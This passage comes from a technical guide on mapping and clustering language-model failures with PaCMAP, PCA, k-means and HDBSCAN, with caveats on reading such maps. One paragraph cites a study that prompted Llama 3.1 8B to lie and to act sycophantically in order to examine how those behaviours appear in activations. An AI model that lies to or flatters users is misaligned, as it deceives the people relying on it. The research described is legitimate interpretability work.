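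The first two terms grow with d, so they pull pairs together. The third shrinks as d grows, so it pushes pairs apart. For neighbours, the slope is 10/(10 + d)², and for further pairs it has a size of 1/(1 + d)². To get the force on a point, the slope must be multiplied by 2r, because d changes by 2r for each unit of distance. With both weights at 1, the results are:

| d | Distance on the map, r | Neighbour slope | Further slope | Pull on neighbours | Push on further pairs |
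|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.15 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 9.95 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

Two points in the same place exert no force on each other, but the push between a further pair grows quickly once they are slightly apart. At a distance of 0.5, the push on a further pair is 0.20, while the pull on a neighbour pair is only 0.08. The push stops unrelated cases from piling up, and the weak pull means that PaCMAP does little to bring neighbours closer when they are already almost touching.

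At middling distances, the pull on neighbours becomes stronger than the push on further pairs. It peaks at a distance of about 1.9, and at a distance of 3 it is three times the push. Neighbours that are slightly too far apart therefore move closer together, while unrelated cases at the same distance move apart slowly.

At a distance of 10, the pull has fallen to less than a tenth of its maximum and the push to less than a hundredth. Moving a stray neighbour closer would then barely reduce the loss, so PaCMAP does little to bring it back. Wang and colleagues warn that neighbours placed too far apart early on may never come back together, which can split one real group into two on the map. Two separate groups at that distance also hardly affect each other, so the final stage does little to correct the gap between them.

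PaCMAP uses the original distances to choose which pairs go on its lists, but not in the loss. The loss pulls two pairs of neighbours together equally strongly if they are equally far apart on the map, even if one pair is 1 apart in the original features and the other is 50 apart. Moving four well-separated groups ten times further apart without changing the order of the distances could leave the lists, and therefore the loss, unchanged. So the width of a gap on the map doesn't measure the gap in the original features.

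### From the starting position to the final map

The original distances can still influence the map through the starting position. By default, PaCMAP begins with the PCA map, shrunk to a hundredth of its size, and then moves the points 450 times. It changes the weights in three phases:

| Steps | Neighbours | Mid-near pairs | Further pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2 | falls from 1,000 towards 3 | 1 |
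| 101–200 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 201–450 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The slope of the mid-near term is only about 0.0001, but it stays nearly constant up to distances far beyond 10. With a weight of 1,000, mid-near pairs act like springs, pulling harder the farther apart they are. In the first step, when PaCMAP arranges the groups, the pull on a mid-near pair at a distance of 10 is about 60 times as strong as the pull on a neighbour pair at the same distance.

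By the second phase, the pull on mid-near pairs at that distance is only about an eighth of the pull on neighbours. The neighbour weight of 3 draws each case's neighbours together, and the pull on them exceeds the push on further pairs at every distance above 0.1.

In the third phase, the mid-near pairs drop out and the neighbour weight falls to 1. At distances up to about 1.5, the push is now stronger than the pull. Wang and colleagues designed this phase to separate groups and sharpen their boundaries, so the clean gaps on a finished map come partly from these last 250 steps. The software can save the map at intermediate stages, so an analyst can see when a gap opened.

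### The PCA step before the search for neighbours

Besides using PCA to set the starting position, PaCMAP may also use it before making the lists of pairs. According to *pacmap comparison*, an article about reproducing PaCMAP's behaviour in a UMAP package, the official software by default reduces any table with more than 100 features to 100 dimensions. Nearly every table of activations or SAE units has more than 100 features. *PaCMAP*, the official software's page on the Python Package Index, says this step speeds up the method "without losing too much accuracy" and lists the `apply_pca` option for controlling it.

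The loss can affect rare kinds of failure most. Suppose there are 1,150 failures and 150 SAE units, and exactly one unit is active in each failure, with a value of 1. A hundred of the units are active in ten failures each, and the other 50 in three each. In the original features, the failures form 150 groups, all equally far apart. PCA keeps the 100 directions with the most variation, which are just enough to separate the large groups from each other and from the small ones. All 50 small groups end up at the same point. PaCMAP's later steps can't separate them by their features, because that information is gone.

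The step can also help by removing noise. In the example with 4,096 activations, reducing the data to 100 dimensions would ideally leave typical distances of 14.1 within a class and 14.7 between classes. That difference of about 4% is still small, but the original distances, 90.5 and 90.6, differed by only about 0.1%.

Tests on other data show that this setting can change a map considerably. *pacmap comparison* mapped a gene-expression dataset with PaCMAP and UMAP, and the two maps looked little alike until UMAP's input was also reduced to 100 dimensions. *Way Too Many Images of PaCMAP Embeddings*, a set of experiments with PaCMAP's code, turned this reduction off for the same dataset and for a collection of newsgroup posts, and both maps changed visibly. For a table of failures, it makes sense to draw the map with and without the reduction, especially since mapping a few hundred cases takes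 little time.

### Tests on data of known shape

Wang and colleagues compared PaCMAP with other methods on data whose true shape they knew. The datasets included a three-dimensional scan of a mammoth skeleton and an S-shaped sheet with a hole in it. Another had 125 small groups in 50 dimensions, nested inside 25 medium groups, which were nested inside five large ones.

The test of overall arrangement used random triples of cases. The score was the share of triples in which the case closer to the third in the original data was also closer to it on the map, so guessing would score 0.5. The comparison also included TriMap, an earlier method that works with triples of cases.

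| Data | t-SNE | UMAP | TriMap | PaCMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped sheet | 0.722 | 0.800 | 0.838 | 0.866 |
| Mammoth | 0.701 | 0.816 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Nested groups | 0.508 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.801 |

Of the three, the nested groups most resemble a set of failures with kinds and subkinds. Every method kept the 125 small groups intact, so a case's nearest neighbour on the map always came from its own small group. t-SNE and UMAP scattered the small groups almost at random, while PaCMAP tended to put related ones near each other. But none of the maps visibly separated the medium or large groups, so an analyst without labels to colour the points by would have seen 125 groups and no clear sign that they belonged to five large groups.

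PaCMAP's advantage was smaller on more ordinary data. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, PaCMAP scored 0.619 and UMAP scored 0.614. On 400 photographs of faces, which is closer in size to a typical set of failures, PaCMAP scored 0.761, UMAP 0.754 and t-SNE 0.739.

The faces also show how much detail a map of a small dataset can lose. A classifier identified the person correctly 96.5% of the time from the original features, but only 61.4% from positions on the PaCMAP map, 59.0% on the t-SNE map and 56.2% on the UMAP map. Part of the drop may be due to the classifier having few examples of each person to learn from. But a map of several hundred failures that fall into many small kinds could lose a similar amount of detail.

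The researchers ran each method with three settings and reported its best result on each measure, which is fair to PaCMAP's competitors. PaCMAP was also faster, taking 52 seconds on MNIST compared with 69 for UMAP and 14 minutes for t-SNE. The difference doesn't matter for a few hundred failures, because all three methods processed the 400 faces in four seconds or less. Wang and colleagues also mapped the activations of an image classifier, ResNet-50, but published only the pictures.

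### Where the overall arrangement comes from

PaCMAP starts from a PCA projection, which already preserves much of the overall shape of the data, so its good results could come from this starting position instead of its mid-near pairs. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran PaCMAP from random positions. It still recovered the overall shape of the mammoth and the S-shaped sheet, and did so better as they raised the number of mid-near pairs per case from zero to eight. This is good evidence that the mid-near pairs work as intended.

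They may not make much difference when PaCMAP starts from PCA, as it normally does. *pacmap comparison* gave UMAP the same kind of start, and its maps of the mammoth and the two-dimensional curve became much more like PaCMAP's. UMAP still twisted and tore the S-shaped sheet more than PaCMAP did. UMAP's usual start worked better on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. It nearly unrolled the sheet, whereas PaCMAP's PCA start kept it rolled up. These comparisons were made by eye, without scores, but they suggest that the start explains a large part of PaCMAP's reputation.

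*Way Too Many Images of PaCMAP Embeddings* tested the mid-near pairs by setting their weight to zero while keeping the PCA start. Many of the maps hardly changed, but for some datasets measures of overall structure got worse, and the map of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, split into three chunks. This is probably because the photographs vary so much along the first two PCA directions that the points started too far apart for the short-range forces to act. Replacing the mid-near pairs with completely random pairs also made map distances match the original distances less well on several datasets, so choosing the second closest of six has some effect.

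This sensitivity to the size of the starting map matters when comparing layers, because activation vectors can grow longer with depth. Multiplying every feature by ten doesn't change which cases are neighbours, but with PaCMAP's default PCA step, it makes the starting map ten times wider. Maps of two layers could therefore differ partly because one started wider. Dividing each layer's features by a single number, chosen to give all layers the same overall spread, would remove this difference without changing the neighbours.

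Even with a good start, the arrangement of groups can depend on arbitrary settings. The same experiments mapped MNIST with three schedules for the mid-near weight in the first phase. With the normal schedule, the group of ones moved from the left of the map to the right. With a constant weight of 500 it ended in the middle, and with a weight of 50 it stayed on the left. The groups kept their shapes, but their relative positions changed. Scores on random triples were almost the same, at 0.61, 0.64 and 0.62, so they don't help much in choosing between the arrangements. On all three maps, only about 15% of a digit image's 15 nearest neighbours in the original data were still among its 15 nearest.

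Kim and Wang, who didn't develop PaCMAP, tested it against a rival method they were proposing, GLoMAP. They bent flat rectangles into three curved surfaces and checked whether each method could recover the rectangle. PaCMAP succeeded on two of the three, but its map of an S-shaped sheet was still S-shaped. It also failed to show all the levels of the nested groups, as did every other method except GLoMAP.

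Another of their datasets had ten small spheres inside a large shell, in 101 dimensions. PaCMAP attached the shell's points to the spheres, so the map showed ten groups instead of eleven. *pacmap comparison* tested similar data, and there the shell appeared as a large separate blob. It cautions that the blob may be an artefact of Annoy, the program PaCMAP used to find approximate nearest neighbours. According to PyPI, the official PaCMAP software has since replaced Annoy with FAISS as its default. The number of visible groups might therefore depend on the software version, so a published map of failures should state which version was used.

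### LocalMAP

*Dimension Reduction with Locally Adjusted Graphs* (2024), by PaCMAP's developers, addresses a different weakness. Distances in high dimensions are unreliable, so the list of neighbours can include pairs that belong to different groups. These false neighbours hold the groups together on the map. PaCMAP's further pairs often fail to separate them, because the method picks those pairs at random from the whole dataset. If a map has twenty equal groups, on average only one of a case's twenty further pairs is in any particular group next to it. Most of the others are too far away to push noticeably.

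LocalMAP changes the final phase of PaCMAP in two ways. It adjusts the weight of each neighbour pair based on the distance between its two points on the developing map, to reduce the influence of likely false neighbours. It also replaces the further pairs with random pairs of non-neighbours that are close together on the map. The official software's default limit for "close" is a distance of 10, roughly where the ordinary push between non-neighbours has almost disappeared.

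These changes should make real groups easier to see, but they could also mislead anyone using a map to discover kinds of failure. LocalMAP uses the developing map to decide which links between original neighbours to treat as false. If an earlier phase has split a group by accident, these may include the links across the split, and the final phase may then widen the gap. A group that appears with LocalMAP but not with PaCMAP could be a real group that PaCMAP missed or an accidental split that LocalMAP exaggerated, and you can't tell which from the two maps alone.

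### Placing new cases

After finding groups, an analyst may want to know where next month's failures fall. PCA can place them immediately, because its formula for y works for any x. PaCMAP finds positions only for the cases it starts with and doesn't produce such a formula.

The official software includes a `transform` method for adding cases to an existing map. This method places cases differently from the original mapping process, so even a case from the original dataset can land in a different position. A simple check is to pass some of the original cases through it and measure how far they move. If they typically move as far as the gaps between groups, the new positions are too unreliable to show which group a case belongs to.

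Redrawing the map with the old and new cases together avoids this problem, but every position can change, so the analyst has to match the new groups to the old ones. Another solution is to train a neural network to turn features into map positions. PaCMAP's developers offer two such methods, Parametric PaCMAP and its successor, ParamRepulsor.

Kim and Wang built iGLoMAP, a similar version of their own method. At each training step, it calculates where a batch of points should move and adjusts the network so that its outputs match the new positions. They trained it on 60,000 MNIST digits, then used it to map 10,000 new ones, and the new map looked almost identical to the original. A network trained on a few hundred failures would have far less data to learn from.

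All of these methods except redrawing give every new case a position on the existing map, even if it resembles nothing there, so a new kind of failure may appear inside an old group. Measuring the distance from each new case to its nearest old cases in the original features can help detect this. If that distance is much larger than the usual distance between neighbours, the case's position on the map means little.

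## Drawing the map and reading it

Besides the table of cases and features, PaCMAP needs a seed and three settings: the number of neighbours per case (`n_neighbors`), the ratio of mid-near pairs to neighbour pairs (`MN_ratio`), and the ratio of further pairs to neighbour pairs (`FP_ratio`). Wang and colleagues varied each setting on the mammoth and MNIST datasets and compared the maps by eye.

| Setting | Default | Effect of changing it |
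|---|---|---|
| Neighbours per case | 10 | With more neighbours, groups became more compact and the mammoth lost details such as its feet |
| Mid-near ratio | 0.5 | Little changed over a wide range, but leaving these pairs out or adding very many damaged the map |
| Further ratio | 2 | The map changed without a clear pattern, though more pairs may have pushed groups of digits apart |

Both ratios multiply the number of neighbours, so changing `n_neighbors` changes all three lists. Raising it from 10 to 30 gives each case 30 neighbour pairs, 15 mid-near pairs and 60 further pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest leaving the mid-near ratio at 0.5. For a few hundred failures, it makes sense to leave the further ratio alone too and draw maps with 5, 10 and 20 neighbours, the values they used in their comparisons. The analyst should choose these values in advance and keep all three maps, because picking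 the map with the clearest groups favours groups that appear by chance.

The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. PaCMAP picks its mid-near and further pairs at random, so two runs with different seeds can produce different maps even from the same starting position. TorchDR, a library with its own version of PaCMAP, leaves the seed unset by default, so an analyst who wants to redraw the same map has to set `random_state`. A map drawn with a fixed seed can still show groups that aren't in the data, so a later check compares maps from many seeds.

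The analyst should also record which software drew the map, because the scale of the starting position can affect the result. TorchDR's default scaling factor is 0.0001, while the official software uses 0.01.

### The smallest group that can appear

The number of neighbours limits how small a group can be and still stand apart on the map. Suppose that 12 of 400 failures share a cause and are closer to each other than to any other failure. With 30 neighbours per case, each of the 12 has 11 neighbours from the group and 19 from outside it, so 228 of the group's 360 neighbour pairs pull its members towards other kinds of failure.

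The forces from the previous section suggest what happens next. Suppose all 19 of a failure's outside neighbours belong to a larger group about 3 units away on the map. In the final phase, each neighbour pulls with a force of 0.15, for a total of about 2.9. A further pair at that distance pushes with a force of only 0.05, so it would take about 57 of them to balance the pull. If the larger group has 100 cases, each of the 12 failures has only about 30 further pairs with it, counting both sides' lists. The 12 will therefore tend to drift to the edge of the larger group or into it, where they are easy to miss.

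If PaCMAP uses ten neighbours per case, a case in a kind of failure with 12 members can have all ten neighbours within that kind. Its own neighbour pairs then don't pull it towards other kinds, and the further pairs push the 12 cases away from the rest.

A group needs at least one more member than the number of neighbours for all its neighbour pairs to stay inside it. That means 11 members with the default of 10 neighbours, and 31 with 30. A smaller group can still stand apart if its outside neighbours lie in many directions and their pulls cancel out. Lowering the number of neighbours leaves fewer links to hold each group together, so a real group can break into pieces.

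The software can also raise the number of neighbours without the analyst noticing. According to PyPI, setting `n_neighbors` to `None` gives 10 neighbours for tables with fewer than 10,000 cases, and 10 + 15 × (log₁₀ n − 4) for larger tables, where n is the number of cases. An analyst who adds successes until the table has 100,000 rows gets 25 neighbours per case. The 12 failures that stood apart on a map of failures alone could then be lost among the other cases.

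### A PCA map for comparison

A PCA map of the same table is quick to draw and has no neighbour setting to choose. If a group stands apart on it, the gap also exists in the features, because PCA can't push cases further apart than they are. A PaCMAP map that shows the same gap adds little evidence, since PaCMAP normally starts from the PCA map. If a group appears only on the PaCMAP map, PCA's two directions may have hidden it or PaCMAP may have created it, and comparing the two maps won't show which.

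Even a real gap on a PCA map may matter little. *LayerFlow* (2025) describes a tool for exploring how a language model's representations change between layers. An expert used it to examine PCA maps of words from the middle layers of BERT, an early language model. The maps showed a line from each word to its nearest neighbour in the original features, and many of these lines ran between two groups that looked separate.

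This can happen when most of the variation lies in directions that the map leaves out. Suppose two groups are 3 apart on the map, but any two cases typically differ by 20 in the other directions. In the original features, two cases at the same spot on the map are 20 apart, and two cases from different groups are √(20² + 3²), or about 20.2, apart. The gap between the groups is real, but it barely affects which cases are nearest neighbours. Lines between nearest neighbours are easy to add to a PaCMAP map too, and many lines between two groups are a reason to distrust the division.

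### Colouring the map and opening cases

The next step is to colour the same map separately by outcome, task, the model's answer, length and source. If one of these properties matches a group, it may explain the group without having anything to do with how the model fails.

Colouring by answer matters because a model's activations often reflect its answer more than the correct one. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) shows this for RoBERTa-Large, a language model trained to detect offensive text. The study used Mapper, which draws a network of small overlapping groups instead of single points. The network looked fragmented when coloured by the human labels but divided into smooth regions when coloured by the model's predictions. Errors occur where the two colourings disagree, so a map coloured only by outcome would show scattered patches of errors. An analyst could mistake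 each patch for a separate kind of failure.

Length can mean the number of tokens in an answer or the length of its activation vector, and both are worth checking. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* tested whether the main PCA direction at one layer simply followed vector length, first by computing the correlation between the two and then by repeating the PCA with every vector scaled to length 1. If a group disappears after this scaling, its position was probably due to vector length.

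A case's source includes the dataset, the prompt template and any special instructions. *Representations in Motion* (2026) studied lying by telling Llama 3.1 8B to "Give answers that oppose what is true". It used separate instructions for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and for hallucination. On a single map, all these cases might form three groups because of the three sets of instructions, regardless of how the model responded.

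Once colouring the map has ruled out the obvious explanations, the analyst should read some cases from the middle and edge of each group, pairing each edge case with a similar success, as Huang and colleagues do. Mixing in a few failures from elsewhere on the map can also help, since a reader can find a common theme in almost any ten cases.

### What can be read from a map

An analyst can use a PaCMAP map to judge which cases are near each other, but only provisionally. On the MNIST maps described earlier, only about 15% of a digit's 15 nearest neighbours in the original features were still among its 15 nearest on the map. Before concluding that two particular failures are alike, the analyst should check their distance in the original features.

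The area of a group on the map doesn't show how varied its members are. Suppose two distant groups contain 100 failures each, and one is ten times as spread out as the other in the original features. The order of distances within each group can be the same, which gives the same lists of neighbours. Because the loss ignores the original distances, both groups can then cover about the same area on the map. For the same reason, the width of the gap between two groups doesn't show how different they are. The number of points in a group shows how many failures it contains, as long as the points don't cover each other up.

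The axes of a PaCMAP map have no meaning. The loss depends only on distances between points on the map, so rotating or flipping the map doesn't change it. Each PCA axis, by contrast, is a fixed weighted sum of the features, and people can sometimes name what it represents. In the *LayerFlow* study, the expert looked at PCA maps of the word "cell" and found that the second axis separated biological cells from prison cells in three of the layers.

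Because of these limits, it is safest to treat the map as a picture and take measurements from the original features. *Representations in Motion* includes PCA maps for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B but computes every similarity score from the full activations.

### Regions that match the answer

Searches found no language-model study that maps failures with PaCMAP. Published maps of language-model behaviour mostly use PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses all three to study how six models refuse requests, and reports distinct subgroups in their activations. The rules for reading PaCMAP maps therefore have to draw on maps made with other methods.

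One of these maps, from *TopoMap++* (Guardieiro, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2024), shows why it helps to colour by answer. The researchers gave 6,669 multiple-choice questions from ARC, a collection of school-level tests, to Llama 2 7B, which answered 71.6% of them correctly. For each question, they recorded 4,096 activations after the last attention layer, close to the model's final output.

Their method begins with the shortest network of lines that connects all the cases in the original features. It lays this network out on a plane, then enlarges the dense regions to make them easier to see. Distances within a region keep their proportions but can't be compared with distances in another region.

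The map had five dense regions. Four lay on the outside, one for each answer letter (A, B, C and D), and every answer in them was correct. The fifth, in the centre, contained a mixture of letters, and most of the answers there were wrong. Errors also occurred in twelve sparser branches outside the five regions, where between 14% and 34% of answers were wrong.

We would expect the letter to determine where a question lies, because the activations come from just before the model outputs a letter. The central region may contain the questions for which no letter was clearly the most likely output. An analyst could check this by colouring the map according to the probability the model gave its chosen letter. If that probability was low in the central region and higher elsewhere, the map would add little to what the probability already shows.

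Difficulty is another possible explanation. ARC divides its questions into an Easy set and a Challenge set, and the four outer regions contained only Easy questions. The model scored 77.6% on the Easy set and 59.7% on the Challenge set. Given the overall score, this means two thirds of the questions were Easy and about half of all the errors were on Easy questions. The Easy label therefore can't explain the errors by itself, but a finer measure of difficulty might.

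B and C are more common in the central region and more scattered across the map than the other letters, so Guardieiro and colleagues suggest that they may be the model's default choices when it doesn't know the answer. The totals support this for B, which the model chose 345 more times than it was correct. They barely support it for C, where the difference was only 40.

So the map separates confident successes from a mixed region with many errors, but it doesn't divide the errors into kinds. It also could not have highlighted a rare kind, because each region had to contain at least 50 questions. The same study also mapped 17,520 hours of weather and taxi records from Times Square. With a minimum region size of 1% of those hours, the method missed a small but distinct group of rainy hours that earlier researchers had found by hand.

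A third map from the study shows that images can group by source. It covers 363,134 images of cars and people, all cut from 46 minutes of video of one street junction. Two of its six dense regions each consisted of pictures of a different parked car, and another consisted of pictures of a person who stayed in the same place throughout. Failures from near-identical prompts could form groups in the same way.

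### A horn traced by layers

A striking shape on the map may have nothing to do with failure. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) introduced FalseCite, a collection of 82,000 false claims for testing whether invented citations make models hallucinate. In Falcon 7B, adding a random citation to the claims raised the hallucination rate from 62% to 78%. The researchers then plotted internal activations to see whether hallucinated answers looked different from the others.

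The points formed a curved horn whether or not the answers were hallucinated. Each point represented the activations at one layer for one answer, and Mao and colleagues attribute the shape to how these change from layer to layer. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) also plotted many layers together, using PCA on three other language models, and found similar smooth curves that followed the order of the layers. Such a horn therefore probably reflects the model's depth rather than its errors.

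Mao and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to divide the points into groups. They chose the number of groups that brought the groups' hallucination rates closest, on average, to either 0% or 100%. This choice favours differences between groups, but they still saw no obvious pattern. Two groups seemed to have a slightly higher hallucination rate than the rest, though the paper doesn't give the rates.

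Even this slight difference could come from the way the researchers chose the points. They included points from all 32 layers of each answer without hallucinations, but from only five layers of each hallucinated answer, chosen because attention in those layers correlated most strongly with the hallucinated tokens. Suppose there were 100 answers of each type. If layer 20 were among the five layers chosen for every hallucinated answer, half of its points would be hallucinations, while a layer that was never chosen would have none. Groups in different parts of the horn would then have different hallucination rates, even if the two types of answer had identical activations at every layer.

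Labelling errors could also have hidden a real difference. GPT-4.1 judged which answers were hallucinated, and it was right 75.2% of the time on a separate benchmark. A cleaner design would plot one point per answer, taken from the same layer for all answers. Anyone plotting many layers on one map should colour the points by layer before trying to interpret its shape.

### When reasoning steps outweigh correctness

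The same problem arises when a map combines several moments in a model's reasoning. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) studies CODI and COCONUT, two methods that train a model to reason through internal activations instead of written text. The models, both built on GPT-2, take six internal steps before answering a school maths problem. The paper plots all six steps on the same maps and marks which answers were correct.

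On the PCA map for CODI, the early steps lay to the left of −30 on the main axis and the late steps to the right of 30. COCONUT's steps divided similarly along the second axis. In both models, the main directions tracked how far the reasoning had got. On the COCONUT map, the average path for correctly answered problems lay almost on top of the path for incorrectly answered ones, so the map didn't show whether the reasoning would succeed. On the t-SNE maps, the two average paths overlapped for both models, with only a weak sign of correctness.

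A difference of one or two units between right and wrong answers would be nearly invisible beside a gap of 60 between early and late steps. An analyst could draw a separate map for each step, or subtract each step's average from its activations before drawing a joint map. Either method would remove the average difference between steps but might still reveal nothing about correctness.

Right and wrong answers that overlap on these maps can still differ in other ways. Duraipandian and colleagues added random noise to the models' inputs and measured how much the internal activations changed. In versions of CODI and COCONUT with extra supervision during training, small and medium amounts of noise changed the activations more on problems the models got wrong. A map of the activations without added noise doesn't show this sensitivity.

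*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) helps explain why correctness can be missing from a map even when a probe can detect it. For each of five tasks, the paper measured the share of variance in layer 25 activations that lay along the direction a probe used to distinguish true from false. On three tasks, this truth direction held between 0.49% and 1.01% of the variance, while another direction at right angles to it held 28% to 36%, so a PCA map would almost certainly leave the truth direction out. On the other two tasks, the truth direction held 14% and 17%, so a PCA map would be much more likely to show it.

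PaCMAP would probably miss the weak directions too, because they contribute only about 1% of the squared distance between two cases. The study avoided this problem by using the truth direction as the horizontal axis of its maps. This makes any separation between true and false easy to see, but the axis comes from a probe built to separate them, so the map isn't independent evidence that they form natural groups.

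## Marking out groups with a clustering algorithm

Two people reading the same map can disagree about where one group ends and the next begins, and either may change their mind if the dots are larger. A clustering algorithm assigns cases to groups by a fixed rule. The rule may be a poor one, but anyone with the same data, settings and seed can apply it and get the same groups. An analyst can also apply it to hundreds of redrawn maps or null datasets, as significance tests for groups require.

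### k-means

To use k-means, the analyst first chooses the number of groups, K. The algorithm picks K starting centres, often K of the cases themselves, and then repeats two steps. It assigns each case to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average position of its cases. It stops when no case changes group. The aim is to make

Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

as small as possible, where cᵢ is the centre of the group that contains case i.

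Neither step can increase this sum, but k-means can still stop before it finds the best division. Suppose four cases lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high, and K is 2. The best division puts the two left corners in one group and the two right corners in the other, for a sum of 4. If k-means starts with the two left corners as centres, each right corner joins the left corner at the same height. The centres move to the midpoints of the top and bottom edges, no case changes group, and k-means stops with a sum of 16. People usually run k-means from many starting positions and keep the result with the lowest sum. *Clustering*, in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, also describes k-means++, which picks starting centres that are generally far apart.

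k-means returns K groups even if the data are a featureless cloud, and it puts every case in one of them. It also tends to miss rare kinds of failure, because it tries to form groups of equal variance, as scikit-learn notes. Suppose 388 failures form a round group on a map, with a standard deviation of 3 in each direction, and another 12 form a tight group 12 units from its centre. With K at 2, separating the 12 leaves a sum of about 7,000. Cutting the large group in half and leaving the 12 attached to the nearer half gives about 5,800, so k-means prefers the wrong answer.

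### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN (Hierarchical Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise) searches for crowded regions separated by emptier ones. It determines the number of groups automatically and can leave some cases ungrouped. The documentation for hdbscan, a Python implementation of the algorithm, divides the process into five steps.

The first step makes isolated cases more distant. The core distance of a case is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is small in crowded regions. HDBSCAN replaces the ordinary distance d(a, b) between two cases with

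max( core(a), core(b), d(a, b) )

This prevents a few stray cases from joining two groups. Suppose a gap of 4 separates two dense groups, and three stray cases cross it at intervals of 1. By ordinary distance, steps of 1 lead from one group to the other. But with k at 5, the middle stray has a core distance of slightly more than 2, because only two other cases are closer to it than 2. Every step to or from it therefore counts as more than 2.

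HDBSCAN then connects all the cases with the shortest possible network of lines, as TopoMap++ does, but uses the new distances. In the third step, it turns this network into a hierarchy by removing the lines from longest to shortest, which breaks the data into smaller and smaller pieces, down to single cases.

The fourth step simplifies the hierarchy using a minimum group size that the analyst chooses. If removing a line cuts off fewer cases than the minimum, HDBSCAN treats those cases as having dropped out and keeps the rest as the same group. A group splits in two only if both pieces reach the minimum.

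In the last step, HDBSCAN chooses the groups that persist longest as the distance threshold falls. It measures persistence with λ = 1/distance and gives each group a stability of

Σ (λₚ − λ_birth)

where λ_birth is the value at which the group appeared and λₚ the value at which case p left it. Suppose a group of 40 appears at a distance of 5 (λ = 0.2) and splits into two halves at a distance of 2 (λ = 0.5). Its stability is 40 × 0.3, or 12. If both halves stay intact until a distance of 1 (λ = 1), each has a stability of 20 × 0.5, or 10. Their total of 20 is more than 12, so HDBSCAN reports two groups. If the halves had fallen apart at a distance of 1.6, their total would have been only 5, and HDBSCAN would have reported one.

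Cases outside all the chosen groups get the label −1, for noise. The label means only that a case has too few close neighbours, and such a case may be the only example so far of a serious problem. Setting the minimum group size too high can also hide a serious problem, because 12 failures that share a cause can't form their own group if the minimum is 15.

DBSCAN, an older algorithm used in several of the studies below, applies one distance threshold to the whole dataset, so a threshold that suits a dense group may break up a looser one. HDBSCAN builds a hierarchy of groups and can choose each group from a different level. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017) shows that cutting this hierarchy at a single distance gives exactly the groups that a variant of DBSCAN would find at that distance.

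HDBSCAN can label most of a dataset as noise. In *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, a LessWrong post, Lim, Tantia and Sinem (2024) grouped SAE units instead of cases, comparing the patterns that the units contribute to the activations. HDBSCAN left out more than 90% of the units in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2, it grouped about 35% of the units in one layer and fewer in the others. The groups it found were often easy to interpret. One contained 17 units that respond to compass directions, and another contained units for the days of the week plus one for "yesterday". Groups like these could help map failures, because an analyst could add up the activity of related units and use the total as one feature.

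### The silhouette score

Both algorithms produce groups without showing how well separated they are. A common measure of separation is the silhouette score, which comes from Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*. For a single case, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

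Suppose a failure is 2, 3 and 4 away from the other three members of its group, so its average distance to them, a, is 3. Its average distance is 6 to a second group and 9 to a third, so b, the smaller of the two averages, is 6. The silhouette is (6 − 3)/6, or 0.5. If a were 6 and b were 3, it would be −0.5, which suggests that the failure belongs in the nearest other group. The score for a whole division is the average silhouette over all cases.

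The same groups can have very different silhouette scores depending on which features are used to calculate distances. In the earlier example with 4,096 activations, distances within the two classes were almost the same as distances between them, so the correct division scores only about 0.001. The score would be about 0.04 after an ideal reduction to 100 dimensions, and about 0.7 if distances were measured only along the direction in which the classes differ.

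The score also tends to be higher for compact, round groups. If a tight group lies at the centre of a wide ring of cases, a case on the ring is on average 1.27 radii from the rest of the ring but only about 1 radius from the central group. Its silhouette is therefore about −0.21, even though the two groups are completely separate. *Silhouette (clustering)*, an encyclopedia article, describes this problem with nested groups and refers readers to DBCV (density-based clustering validation), a related index for groups of any shape.

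Leaving out noise points before computing the score removes the cases that fit worst, so a strict setting that discards half the data can score higher than a lenient one that keeps nearly all of it. It is best to report the share of noise next to the score.

### The map, ten dimensions or the original features

An analyst can run a clustering algorithm on the two-dimensional map, on a projection with ten or so dimensions, or on the original features. Clustering the map produces groups that match what a reader sees, but it also reproduces the map's mistakes. If PaCMAP has split one real group in two, the algorithm will probably report two. HDBSCAN is at a particular disadvantage on a PaCMAP map because it relies on density, which the map doesn't reliably preserve.

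Eleven points can be equally distant from each other in ten dimensions, but only three can on a plane, so groups that would overlap on a map may stay separate in ten dimensions. But nobody can check a ten-dimensional projection by eye, and PaCMAP and UMAP still pull some cases together and push others apart, as they do on a plane. PCA can't create gaps in any number of dimensions, though it may drop a direction that distinguishes two kinds of failure.

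Clustering the original features avoids errors from the projection, but distances between points become nearly equal when there are many features. The scikit-learn documentation warns that Euclidean distances become inflated in very high dimensions and suggests running PCA before k-means.

Choosing features carefully can also reduce the problem. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a toolkit that represents each text by the highest value each SAE unit reaches at any token, then clusters the texts by those values. Because the units have readable meanings, a user can restrict the clustering to chosen properties. Someone studying failures could leave out units that respond to a question's topic, which would make the groups less likely to follow subject matter.

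A sensible default for a few hundred failures is to cluster the original features, or a PCA version of them, and colour the PaCMAP map by cluster. If each colour fills one clump, the clustering and the map agree. If one colour is scattered over several clumps, the map may have split a group, or the algorithm may have merged several. Clustering the map itself can't reveal such a disagreement.

### Mountain Car: 17 groups or 42

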